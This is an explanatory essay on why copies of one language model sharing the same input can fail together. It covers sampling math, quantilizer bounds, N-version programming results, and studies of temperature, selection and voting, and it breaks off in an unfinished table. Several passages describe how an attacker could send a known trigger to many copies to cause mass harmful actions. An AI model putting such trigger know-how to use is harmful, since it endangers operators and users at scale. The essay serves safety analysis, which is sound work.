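# Shared inputs as common triggers of rare harmful actions across copies of an AI model

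## Many copies, one model and the same input

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Training fixes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, which are then stored as files. A company can load the same files onto thousands of processors, so that one instance answers a customer while another writes code and a third works through somebody's inbox. Each instance is a copy that has the same weights as the others but makes its own random choices.

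Copies of one model also tend to read the same things. A copy's input is everything it reads before it acts: the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, any documents it opens and whatever its tools return. Some of this is private to one user, but some reaches thousands of copies, because one company wrote the standing instructions for all of them or because they all looked up the same popular web page. A shared input is an input, or part of one, that many copies receive.

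Suppose a developer tests a model, finds that it does something harmful about once in a million actions, and deploys ten thousand copies. Whether the low rate still protects anybody depends on whether the failures happen separately or all at once. An operator can probably notice and clean up occasional failures, but probably not several thousand in the same minute. An input that makes the rare action likely could cause that many if every copy received it.

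### From an input to a random draw

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given an input, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be roughly 87%, 12% and 1.6% at a temperature of $T = 1$. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even (at $T = 2$ they are roughly 67%, 24% and 9%), while lowering it concentrates them on the highest-scoring token.

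The weights, the temperature and the input determine the probability of each possible next token, but the model draws the token at random according to those probabilities. Because of this sampling randomness, two copies with identical weights and inputs usually write different texts. If they draw different tokens at the fifth word, for example, each copy continues from a different opening, and their texts diverge further.

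It is easy to make too much of that variety. There are a great many ways to word an email that gives away a password, and each exact wording can have a minute probability while the sum over all of them is close to 1. So the useful quantity is the sum. Write $H$ for the set of outputs that count as harmful; then the failure probability at an input $x$ is

$$p(x) = \sum_{y \in H} P(y \mid x),$$

the chance that one copy acts harmfully when it gets $x$. Two copies can differ in every sentence and still do the same thing.

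The average failure rate is the mean of $p(x)$ over the inputs that copies receive, weighted by how often each input occurs. A tail action is one whose probability, averaged this way over ordinary inputs, is very low. It can still be likely on a particular input. A trigger is an input, or part of one, where $p(x)$ is far above the average failure rate.

A harmless example is the question of whether a seahorse emoji exists. It does not; a proposal for one failed in 2018. The website seahorse-bench publishes language models' answers to the question in numbered runs. Run 4 of Kimi K2 opens with "Yes", offers a unicorn, a horse's face and an octopus, retracts each, states that there is no standalone seahorse and then claims that a 2023 update added one. Run 6 of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also opens with "Yes". The wording varies between runs, but the mistake recurs. Not all models make it. In the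 test reported in heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, GPT-5 struggled and Claude did little better, while Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly. The error depends on the combination of weights and input, so sampling again from the same weights does little to correct it.

Two published runs and a journalist's test are thin evidence for an exact value of $p(x)$. Better numbers exist for ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which it developed during 2025 and 2026. OpenAI investigated and found that a "nerdy" personality, which users could select until March 2026, accounted for 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all goblin mentions, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). Those figures imply that nerdy responses averaged about 27 times as many goblin mentions as ChatGPT's responses in general, and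 about 78 times as many as responses outside the nerdy setting. These ratios don't give the chance that any one nerdy response mentions a goblin, but they show a large difference between settings that is lost in the average across all of ChatGPT.

The nerdy setting was a shared input because it gave the same paragraph of instructions to every copy whose user had chosen it. The part that Engadget reprints asks for the world's strangeness to be "acknowledged, analyzed, and enjoyed" and doesn't mention goblins. The link to goblins came from training, where a reward meant for the nerdy style had scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. Someone reading the instructions beforehand would have had little reason to suspect the link.

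Triggers can also be meaningless to a human reader. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) contains transcripts of models whose output collapses into repetition after a string of odd characters. In one, an Nvidia model starts to analyse the string, produces a single Arabic glyph that was not in the input, and repeats it until it hits the length limit. In another, Qwen3-14B writes nearly 15,000 tokens consisting almost entirely of the marker that opens a tool call. Each transcript is a single sample, so neither shows how often another copy would do the same when given the same string. They do show that a short, seemingly meaningless input can produce behaviour that hardly ever appears in normal use.

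### Where the reassuring argument slips

When copies of a model receive the same input, their failures may not be independent, because an input that triggers a harmful action in one copy can trigger it in others. Multiplying the copies' individual failure rates can therefore greatly underestimate the chance that they fail together. For example, if harm occurs once in a million actions, multiplying gives a one-in-a-trillion chance that two given copies both fail and a negligible chance that thousands do.

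The measured rate may be accurate, and each copy does make its own draw, but it doesn't follow that the average rates can be multiplied. Separate draws make failures independent once the input is fixed, and the number to multiply is then $p(x)$, the probability of failure on that input, not the average. Multiplying averages is valid if the copies receive unrelated inputs, or if $p(x)$ is about the same for every input. When copies share an input, the first condition fails, so the multiplication is valid only if the second holds, which an average failure rate does not establish.

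Take two imaginary models that both have an average failure rate of one in a million. Model A has $p(x) = 0.000001$ at every input. Model B is harmless everywhere except on one input in 900,000, where $p(x) = 0.9$. Now pick one input at random from ordinary traffic and give it to ten thousand copies. The expected number of failures is 0.01 for either model. With model A that means a single failure about once in a hundred tries, and almost never two. With model B it means nothing at all on 899,999 tries out of 900,000 and then about 9,000 failures at a stroke. The chance that two given copies of model B both fail is $0.81/900{,}000$, or about nine in ten million, which is 900,000 times the one in a trillion that the reassuring argument promised. (How large such clumps get in general depends on how much $p(x)$ varies between inputs, and a formula for the variance makes this exact.)

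The obvious safety test cannot distinguish model A from model B. Suppose the developer draws a million ordinary inputs independently, runs the model once on each and counts the failures. Each run has a one-in-a-million chance of failure under either model, so the counts follow the same distribution. With ten or a hundred times as many inputs, the developer could estimate the average failure rate more precisely, but still could not tell the models apart from the count alone.

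A trigger that appears once in 900,000 inputs would be reassuringly rare if shared inputs were a random sample of ordinary traffic, but often they aren't. An operator writes one set of standing instructions and leaves it in place for months. An attacker who finds the trigger can send it to as many copies as will read it. In such cases, the trigger's frequency in ordinary use is almost irrelevant, and the risk depends on whether someone, deliberately or by accident, puts it where many copies will read it.

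### Quantilizers and the trust in human-like actions

The quantilizer, a type of AI agent, depends on this question more than most proposals in AI safety theory because it relies on a distribution of actions that somebody has to trust. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2015. She was worried about agents that look for the best possible action according to a goal that leaves something out. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, gives the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it crashes the market in the process.

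A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $\gamma$ over possible actions. It ranks the actions by estimated usefulness, keeps the top-ranked actions that make up a fraction $q$ of the probability, and draws one of them at random in proportion to $\gamma$. With $q = 0.01$, it draws from the best 1%. At $q = 1$ it reproduces the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it turns into the maximizer that Taylor wanted to avoid.

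The guarantee takes two lines. Throwing away all but a fraction $q$ of the probability means scaling up the remainder by $1/q$, so no action $a$ becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was: $Q(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$. Multiply both sides by a cost $c(a) \ge 0$ and add up over all actions, and the result is

$$E_Q[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,E_\gamma[c].$$

For any non-negative cost $c$, then, the expected cost of the quantilizer is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. The cost must be non-negative because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. The bound holds even if nobody knows what $c$ is, so it covers harms that the designers never thought to list. MIRI adds that, among strategies that keep costs low in this sense, quantilizing achieves the highest estimated usefulness.

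At $q = 0.01$ the factor is 100. If the base distribution contains a disastrous action with probability one in a million, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most one in ten thousand. The probability reaches this bound when the action ranks among the most useful 1% of actions, which is plausible for something like a ruthless shortcut.

All of this depends on how good the base distribution $\gamma$ is. Human behaviour is the usual candidate, because people doing ordinary tasks seldom cause catastrophes and there are plenty of records of such behaviour. MIRI's announcement suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post on how one might build a quantilizer, sets the demanding standard that one should be able to draw from the base distribution "many times and never hit bad outputs". Nobody knows how to write such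 a distribution down, so the post's natural substitute is an imitation model, which is trained to predict what a human would do on a given input. In practice this could be a language model trained on human text, with a prompt that introduces a good person who wants to accomplish the task and is about to describe how. The post concedes that the model may come up with a person who merely thinks of himself as good.

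Its verdict on quantilizers is lukewarm. A simple way to approximate one is to draw $1/q$ samples from the imitation model and keep the best, which for $q = 0.01$ means a hundred draws for every action, and any power this adds also adds danger. One commenter replied that this trade-off is probably not the main problem, and that it matters more whether the training distribution is safe in the first place. Shared triggers are a reason to agree with the commenter, and the seahorse emoji error is a smaller one. *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025), by the independent researcher Theia Vogel, offers two guesses about the error's origin. Either many people remember such an emoji and their false memory is in the training data, or models and people both infer it from the other sea creatures in the set. If the first guess is right, the model is copying a human error, and a better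 imitation model would make it too.

The phrase "the base distribution" is also ambiguous, because an imitation model gives a different distribution of actions for every input. The bound holds at each input separately, and on a trigger the base chance of harm can be so high that a bound of 100 times that chance rules nothing out.

Even where the base chance is low, the bound limits only the expected harm. If ten thousand copies of a quantilizer each act once a day, with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of harm each time, the expected number of harmful actions is one a day. That average could come from about one copy failing each day, or from 9,999 days without a failure followed by one on which all ten thousand copies fail. If the harm simply adds up, both patterns produce the same total and the expectation is all an operator needs to know. But many harms do not simply add up. One copy that dumps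 a share at the wrong moment loses its owner some money, while ten thousand copies that dump it together could cause the crash in MIRI's example.

The guarantee can be extended to the joint action of all the copies, but each copy that quantilizes separately multiplies the bound on cost by $1/q$. At $q = 0.01$, the joint cost for two copies can be up to 10,000 times that of two draws from the base distribution, and for five copies the factor is ten billion. MIRI's announcement lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly, and the arithmetic is the same for many copies that each act once as for one agent that acts many times. Ranking joint plans and drawing one for the whole fleet would reduce the factor to 100, but a central planner would have to evaluate what ten thousand copies do in combination.

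## Calculating how many copies will fail together

When copies share an input, the number that fail depends on both the random choice of input and the random sampling each copy does separately. The chance that many fail at once depends on how much the failure probability varies between inputs, and calculating it requires only means and variances.

### From one shared input to a spread

Suppose that $n$ copies all receive one input $X$, picked at random from ordinary traffic, and that $X$ turns out to be $x$. With the input fixed, the copies' separate draws make their failures independent, which statisticians call conditional independence, so two given copies both fail with probability $p(x)^2$. (This does assume that the copies don't read each other's output and don't use the same stream of random numbers.)

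Before anyone knows the input, the chance that both copies fail is the average of $p(X)^2$ over all inputs. Write $\bar p$ for the average failure rate. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[p^2] = \bar p^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(p),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of the failure probability across inputs. Multiplying the average rates gives only $\bar p^{\,2}$. A variance is never negative, so the multiplication can err in only one direction, and it is exact only if $p(x)$ is the same on practically every input.

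*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) illustrates this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, so multiplying the overall probabilities gives a 25% chance of two tails. The true figure is 26%, the average of 16% and 36%. The difference of one percentage point is the variance in the probability of tails between conditions, 0.1 squared.

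Neither coin affects the other. A tail on one coin is just evidence about the condition, and therefore about the other coin. The same goes for copies: a failure is a sign that the input is probably a bad one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this theory, give the size of the update. If one copy has failed, the chance that another fails on the same input rises from $\bar p$ to

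$$\bar p + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p}.$$

When $\bar p$ is tiny, even a small variance makes a large difference here, because the formula divides by $\bar p$.

To get the correlation between copies, score each copy 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. A single score has variance $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, and two scores have covariance $E[p^2] - \bar p^{\,2} = \mathrm{Var}(p)$. Dividing one by the other gives

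$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}.$$

The correlation is 0 if $p$ is the same on every input and 1 if every input makes either all copies fail or none. (Estimating it for a real model takes repeated runs on the same inputs.)

Now let $K$ be the number of copies that fail. On a given input $x$, it behaves like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin, with mean $np(x)$ and variance $np(x)(1-p(x))$. The total variance is the average of the variance at each input, plus the variance of the mean from one input to another:

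$$\mathrm{Var}(K) = \underbrace{n\,E[p(1-p)]}_{\text{sampling term}} + \underbrace{n^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)}_{\text{input term}}.$$

The sampling term comes from the copies' separate draws. Lucky and unlucky draws partly cancel, so this term grows in proportion to $n$. The input term comes from the shared input, which pushes every copy in the same direction. Nothing cancels, so this term grows in proportion to $n^2$.

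The same formula in terms of the correlation is

$$\mathrm{Var}(K) = n\,\bar p(1-\bar p)\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is the factor by which shared inputs increase the variance. At $\rho = 0.01$, the factor is 1.09 for a test with ten copies, an increase that would be hard to notice. With 10,000 copies, the factor is about 101, and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about ten times what independence predicts. The input term exceeds the sampling term above roughly $1/\rho$ copies, which is 100 here.

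In a very large fleet, the fraction of copies that fail on an input $x$ is almost exactly $p(x)$. Adding copies makes this fraction more predictable for any one input but doesn't reduce the variation in $p(x)$ between inputs.

### Three fleets with the same average failure rate

Three hypothetical fleets each have 10,000 copies and an average failure rate of one in 10,000. In each round, every copy in a fleet receives the same new input, picked at random. In case A, the failure probability is the same on every input. In case B, one input in 10,000 makes every copy fail, and the rest are harmless. In case C, two inputs in 10,000 make each copy fail with probability 0.5. A mass failure is a round in which thousands of copies fail.

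| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per round | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | about 1 | about 100 | about 71 |
| Correlation between copies | 0 | 1 | about 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a round | 63% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Chance of a mass failure in 1,000 rounds | about 0 | 9.5% | 18% |

In case A, the variance comes entirely from the sampling term and is about 1. In case B, the sampling term is zero because on any given input either every copy fails or none does. The input term is $10{,}000^2 \times 0.0001$, or about 10,000, which gives a standard deviation of about 100. In case C, the variance of $p$ is about 0.00005, so the input term is about 5,000. The sampling term is 0.5, so the copies' own randomness contributes about one part in 10,000 of the variance.

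Case A also describes how the models in cases B and C would behave if each copy received its own unrelated input, so the table compares shared inputs with unrelated ones as well as one model with another.

Over 1,000 rounds, the expected number of failures is 1,000 in each fleet. In case A they are spread across the rounds, and the worst round will probably have five or six. In case B there is a 90% chance that there are no failures. An operator would then have seen ten million harmless actions in a row and might well conclude that the failure rate was below one in a million, when it is one in 10,000. Because those actions came from only 1,000 inputs, they are much weaker evidence than ten million independent actions would be.

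In general, not only in these examples, sharing an input makes it *less* likely that any copy fails in a given round. The chance that no copy fails is $E[(1-p)^n]$, and because $(1-p)^n$ is a convex function of $p$ (its graph bends upwards), its average is at least as large as $(1-\bar p)^n$, the value under independence. The expected number of failures stays the same, so if failures bunch together in some rounds, more rounds must have none.

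Whether sharing inputs is dangerous therefore depends on how total harm grows with the number of copies that fail together. If each failure adds the same amount of harm, the three fleets are equally bad on average. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the expected harm per round is about 2 in case A, 5,000 in case C and 10,000 in case B. The second assumption fits better when a bank can reverse a few frauds a day but not ten thousand, or when the victims of one failure rely on the other copies for help.

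Case A becomes the worse one if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one copy could irreversibly publish a secret. In case A, this happens in 63% of rounds and is practically certain within 1,000 rounds. In case B, there is a 90% chance that the secret stays unpublished through all 1,000. Anyone concerned about this kind of harm should focus on the average failure rate, and giving the copies more varied inputs would increase the risk.

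The correlation alone doesn't determine which fleet is more dangerous either. It is twice as high in case B as in case C, but a mass failure is about twice as likely in case C. An operator who can cope with a hundred failures in a round but not a thousand should prefer case B, and one who can cope with 6,000 should prefer case C. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture all of this.

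The average correlation between pairs of models can understate how often all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined the results of 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 got the answer wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model with the same average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1%. The excess comes from a group of problems that every model gets wrong, which pairwise figures cannot represent. Anyone worried about mass failures needs to know the size of that group. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, and the 90% interval for the ratio of observed to predicted runs from 1.7 to 3.4, so I wouldn't rely on the exact size of the excess.

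### What an attacker changes

The figures for these fleets assume that the shared input is drawn at random from ordinary traffic. Sharing then changes only the spread of the number of failures, and the expected number stays at one per round. An attacker who chooses the input changes the expected number from $n\bar p$ to $n$ times the highest $p(x)$ among the inputs they can supply. The expected number stays at 1 in case A, but rises to 10,000 in case B and 5,000 in case C.

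Even a small chance of attack can add much more risk than accidents do. If an attacker who knows the trigger chooses the input in one round out of a hundred, the fleet in case B has about 101 expected failures per round, 100 of them caused by the attacker.

The two effects can also occur separately. An attacker with many triggers could send a different one to each copy, and nearly all the copies would still fail even though no two shared an input. Once an attacker has chosen a particular trigger, the input is fixed, so the failures are independent again. In case C, about 5,000 copies would fail, give or take 50 or so. An attacker can therefore do damage through a high $p(x)$ alone, even when the correlation is low. Diverse inputs make accidental failures less likely to happen together, but they help against an attacker only if they keep the trigger from reaching the copies or stop it from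 working on them.

### Programs by separate teams

Engineers worked out this theory for ordinary software decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. This appealed to engineers because, if the versions fail independently, a few mediocre programs can be combined into a much more reliable one. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner.

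Eckhardt and Lee asked what "independently" would have to mean. They defined an intensity function $\theta(x)$ as the proportion of all potential programmers whose programs would fail on input $x$.

Each team's program is then a random pick from that population, and $\theta(x)$ has the same role as $p(x)$ does for copies of a model. By the same algebra, separately written versions fail independently only if $\theta(x)$ is constant.

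Eckhardt and Lee had no data on $\theta(x)$, so they assumed a plausible shape for it. About 99% of inputs caused no failures, no input caused more than 10% of programs to fail, and the average failure rate was 0.0002. A majority vote would need five versions to get its failure rate below one in a billion if the versions failed independently, but seventeen under the assumed shape. Redundancy still helped a great deal in this example.

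The best-known test came a year later, in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program in Pascal, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

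Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, where independence predicts about 126. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. The excess is about a hundred standard deviations, too large to be due to chance. A shared teacher doesn't explain it either, because the common faults that were analysed appeared at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others handled only one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a line.

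The published counts also show that failures were concentrated on fewer inputs than independence predicts. At least one version failed on about 16,500 inputs, compared with a predicted 18,800 or so. The average correlation between versions was only about 0.018, but with 27 versions that was enough to produce ten times as many coincident failures as independence predicts. In a fleet of 10,000 copies, a correlation of that size would make the standard deviation of the number of failures about 13 times as large as under independence.

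Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this program, and said that other programs might differ. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment anyway. They blamed the faults on poor testing and what Avizienis called a "casual programming process", and argued that a stricter method would have removed most of them. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions had lower failure rates than those the critics had published for their own experiments. They conceded that one of these comparisons may be unfair, because the other experiment may have used deliberately hard inputs. They also found no sign that the critics had tested for independence.

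Their better argument is a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly. The group tested 20 programs from a development process much closer to the one the critics recommended, and the programs still did not fail independently. In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described fault correlation as debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. These results make independence hard to defend as a default, though they leave open how much correlation to expect and how far good practice can reduce it.

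### Why copies of one model are a harder case

Ordinary software usually does the same thing whenever it gets the same input, so installing a program twice gives no protection against its bugs. A toy example from Littlewood and colleagues has five possible inputs and four programs that a team might write, each of which fails on at least one input. A randomly chosen program fails on a random input with probability 0.0058. Two separately written programs both fail with probability 0.0037, about a hundred times the 0.000034 expected if they failed independently. Two installations of the same randomly chosen program both fail with probability 0.0058, the same as a single installation.

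Copies of a language model have something that identical installations of ordinary software lack, since their sampling randomness lets one copy fail where another doesn't. They still lack the variety that comes from different authors. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that come from different development methods. If two systems have failure probabilities $p_A(x)$ and $p_B(x)$, then

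$$P(\text{both fail}) = \bar p_A\,\bar p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(p_A, p_B).$$

The covariance is positive if the two systems tend to have trouble with the same inputs. It is negative if each tends to cope where the other has trouble, and then they fail together less often than independent systems would. This is possible with different systems, but nobody should count on it. With copies of one model, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the same function, so the covariance is $\mathrm{Var}(p)$, which cannot be negative. For a given amount of variation in failure probability, this is also the largest covariance two systems can have, so identical copies are the worst pairing.

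Programs written by different AI models often fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the anti-missile experiment with AI systems in place of students. It varied the model, the surrounding software and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the 200-test screen. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if they failed independently, and 121 pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs drew the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them. Each combination of model, software and language produced only one program, so the experiment doesn't measure how much programs would differ if the same model wrote several.

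*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) comes closer to the case of identical copies, because it ran two agents built on the same model through a series of tasks. One agent failed 39.4% of the tasks and the other failed 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both would have failed 14.6% of the tasks. Both failed 36.3%, a correlation of about 0.92, so separate random draws did little to make their failures independent. In one arrangement the first agent passes its work to the second, so a bad handover could explain part of the overlap, but the effect also appears when the agents receive the task separately and never see each other's output. These are everyday failures at a rate of nearly 40%, and the correlation for rare harmful actions could be higher or lower.

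The old theory also bears on quantilizers, whose bound on expected harm is only as good as the human-like base distribution behind it. If each sample from an imitation model were equivalent to choosing another programmer at random from Eckhardt and Lee's population, the model's failure probability on an input $x$ would be $\theta(x)$. Copies of it would then fail together as often as the programmers do, with a correlation of about 0.018 on Knight and Leveson's figures. An imitation model that always reproduced one programmer's habits could have the same average failure rate but a correlation close to 1. Designers therefore need the imitation to reproduce the variety among people as well as their usual good behaviour.

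Even if the copies were perfectly varied, many would still fail together on some inputs. On the two tests where eight of the 27 human-written versions failed, the failure rate was about 30%, over 400 times the average. The true rate on those tests is probably lower, because they were picked as the worst two in a million. But if it is anywhere near 30%, a quantilizer that draws from the best 10% of such programs could make failure up to ten times as likely, so its bound would exceed 100% and rule out nothing on those inputs.

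## What random sampling, selection and voting can change

An operator who can't find every trigger can still change how copies choose between possible outputs, by adjusting the temperature, ranking candidate actions and keeping the best, or having copies vote. These methods all change the failure probability $p(x)$, but by how much depends on its starting value. On a trigger, they may barely change it or may even raise it.

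### More randomness in each draw

Take an input that leaves a copy only two options, one harmful and one harmless, and let $p_T$ be the chance of the harmful one at temperature $T$. The formula that turns scores into probabilities then gives

$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\right)^{1/T},$$

so doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the odds. On a trigger with $p = 0.99$, the odds of harm fall from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1, and $p$ falls to about 0.91. On an ordinary input with $p = 0.0001$, the odds rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100, and $p$ rises to about 0.01. The trigger is almost as strong as before, while ordinary failures are a hundred times as common.

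Suppose one input in 10,000 is a trigger of this kind, and 10,000 copies share each input. At a temperature of 1, about one copy fails on an ordinary input and about 9,900 fail on a trigger. At a temperature of 2, the figures are about 99 and 9,100. Mass failures are just as frequent at the higher temperature and nearly as large. The correlation between copies falls from about 0.49 to 0.008 only because there are many more scattered failures on ordinary inputs.

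Lowering the temperature does the reverse. At $T = 0.5$ the failure rate drops to one in a hundred million on ordinary inputs and rises to 0.9999 on the trigger. At $T = 0$ the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so in this example either every copy fails on a given input or none does. Lowering the temperature suits an operator who fears a single irreversible failure more than a mass failure.

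Long outputs are more complicated than this single choice between two options, because the temperature acts on every token while harm is a property of the whole text. Suppose an answer can open with a refusal, which has probability 0.3, or with any of seven harmful phrasings, which have probability 0.1 each. The chance of harm is 0.7 at a temperature of 1 and about 0.8 at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 0 there is no chance of harm, because the refusal is the most likely single opening. A high temperature can also prevent harm by introducing errors into the output. If an attack needs exactly the right 100 tokens, each with probability 0.99 against one alternative, it succeeds 37% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 0.007% of the time at 2, and useful code of the same length would be affected equally.

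Because the arithmetic can go either way, experiments are needed to show what happens in practice. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered each request with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random-number generator) at each of four temperatures, and another model labelled the answers as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 72–82% of requests got the same label in all twenty runs. The label changed between seeds for 5–12% of requests at a temperature of 0 and for 13–24% at a temperature of 1.

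Even at the highest temperature, at least three-quarters of the requests got the same label in all five runs. But most of these stable labels were refusals, and the requests that a model complied with more often also had less stable labels. In a closer analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright-related requests were unstable by Larsen's measure, while none of the self-harm requests were. Some requests in these tests therefore made a model fail in some runs but not others. An unstable request can still cause a mass failure. One request for harmful instructions led to full compliance in 8 of 20 runs, and at that rate 4,000 out of 10,000 copies would comply.

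*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) also found that average failure rates changed little with temperature in most of its experiments. Google's small Gemma 3N E4B model failed on 5.5% of runs at a temperature of zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. Broadwater then gave about 90 risky prompts to Gemma, GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. The failure rate stayed roughly level for the first three models but fell from about 8% to 3% for GPT-OSS-20B. However, gibberish counted as a failure and made up 6.1 of the 7.8 percentage points at a temperature of zero, so the fall may reflect fewer garbled answers rather than fewer harmful ones.

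The direction of the effect is uncertain even in Broadwater's work. A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), describes failures as rising with temperature for the same four models. Both papers used ordinary risky prompts, so they don't show how temperature affects triggers that somebody planted or searched for.

Agents are models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. Changing the temperature can affect the steps they take more than the result. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer questions by searching for and reading documents. No model's accuracy differed by more than two percentage points between temperatures of 0 and 0.7. But the average number of different action sequences in five runs on the same question rose from 1.0 to 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and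 from 1.0 to 2.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison used only 20 questions, and in a separate test an older model, GPT-4o, was nine points more accurate at a temperature of zero.

An operator's runs may also vary less than the settings suggest. Mehta at first got identical action sequences in more than 99% of Gemini runs at a temperature of 0.7. The runs varied properly only after Mehta changed a second setting, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens.

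Future models might fail less consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into bias, a tendency to make the same wrong choice each time, and variance, which comes from inconsistent choices. In a synthetic environment, variance came to make up most of the error as models grew. If harmful actions follow the same pattern, random sampling would do more to keep copies of larger models from failing together. But copies can act differently and still all cause harm, for example by sending differently worded emails that give away the same password.

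### Selecting from the base distribution

Selection can change the failure probability much more than temperature does. Suppose that on some input, harmful actions make up 2% of the base distribution of a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$. If the harmful actions rank highest, they fill the top 1%, and every copy takes one. The bound MIRI announced is 200% here, so it doesn't limit the risk. If the harmful actions all rank below the top 1%, the quantilizer never takes them.

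More generally, if harmful actions have total probability $h$ in the base distribution and rank highest, the quantilizer's failure probability is $h/q$, up to a maximum of 1. An input can therefore make every quantilizer in a fleet fail even if harm is unlikely under the imitation model, as long as $h$ is at least $q$. In the example, about 200 of 10,000 copies would fail if they sampled from the imitation model directly, but all 10,000 would fail as quantilizers. Approximating the quantilizer by drawing a hundred samples and keeping the best is only a little better. At least one sample is harmful 87% of the time, so about 8,700 copies would fail.

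Selection can also remove a trigger that random sampling would barely weaken. If 90% of the base distribution is harmful on some input, but all the harmful actions rank at the bottom for estimated usefulness, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ never takes one on that input. This depends on the usefulness estimate, which copies with the same base distribution usually share. If a shared estimate overrates a harmful shortcut, it does so for every copy.

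These examples assume that the base distribution contains a variety of actions for each input. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, questioned where that variety would come from. He argued that a very good predictor of human behaviour would assign nearly all the probability to one action in a given situation. A worse predictor would spread the probability somewhat, but the spread would reflect the quirks of the learning algorithm more than anything about the person.

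His objection is serious for a quantilizer with a small $q$. Suppose the predictor assigns 99% probability to one action and the other 1% to its own mistakes. If the mistakes rank highest, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ draws only from them. If the 99% action ranks highest, every copy takes that action, and selection adds nothing to plain imitation.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the variety could come from varying the starting situation, because which plan a person makes often depends on what they happen to think of. One could predict what the person would do if the options came in a different order, if the room were slightly colder, or if a random word had just crossed their mind, and then combine the predictions. Shah conceded that this sometimes goes wrong. For example, changing the room temperature would distort a decision about whether to wear a jacket.

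Shah's proposal restores some variety, but this weakens a trigger only if the harmful action depends on the details that change. Someone who would fall for a forged email from their bank would probably also fall for it in a colder room. Even if the harmful action appears in only one in ten of the varied situations, it still makes up a tenth of the base distribution, which is ten times the share it needs to fill the top 1%.

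### Letting copies vote

Copies can also vote, like the separate programs in N-version programming. If three copies read the same input and each fails with probability $p$, the chance that at least two fail is

$$p_{\text{maj}} = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

This assumes only two possible answers, one harmful and one harmless. Another rule is to act only if all three copies choose the same action, so harm requires all three to fail.

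| One copy's failure probability | Majority of three fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
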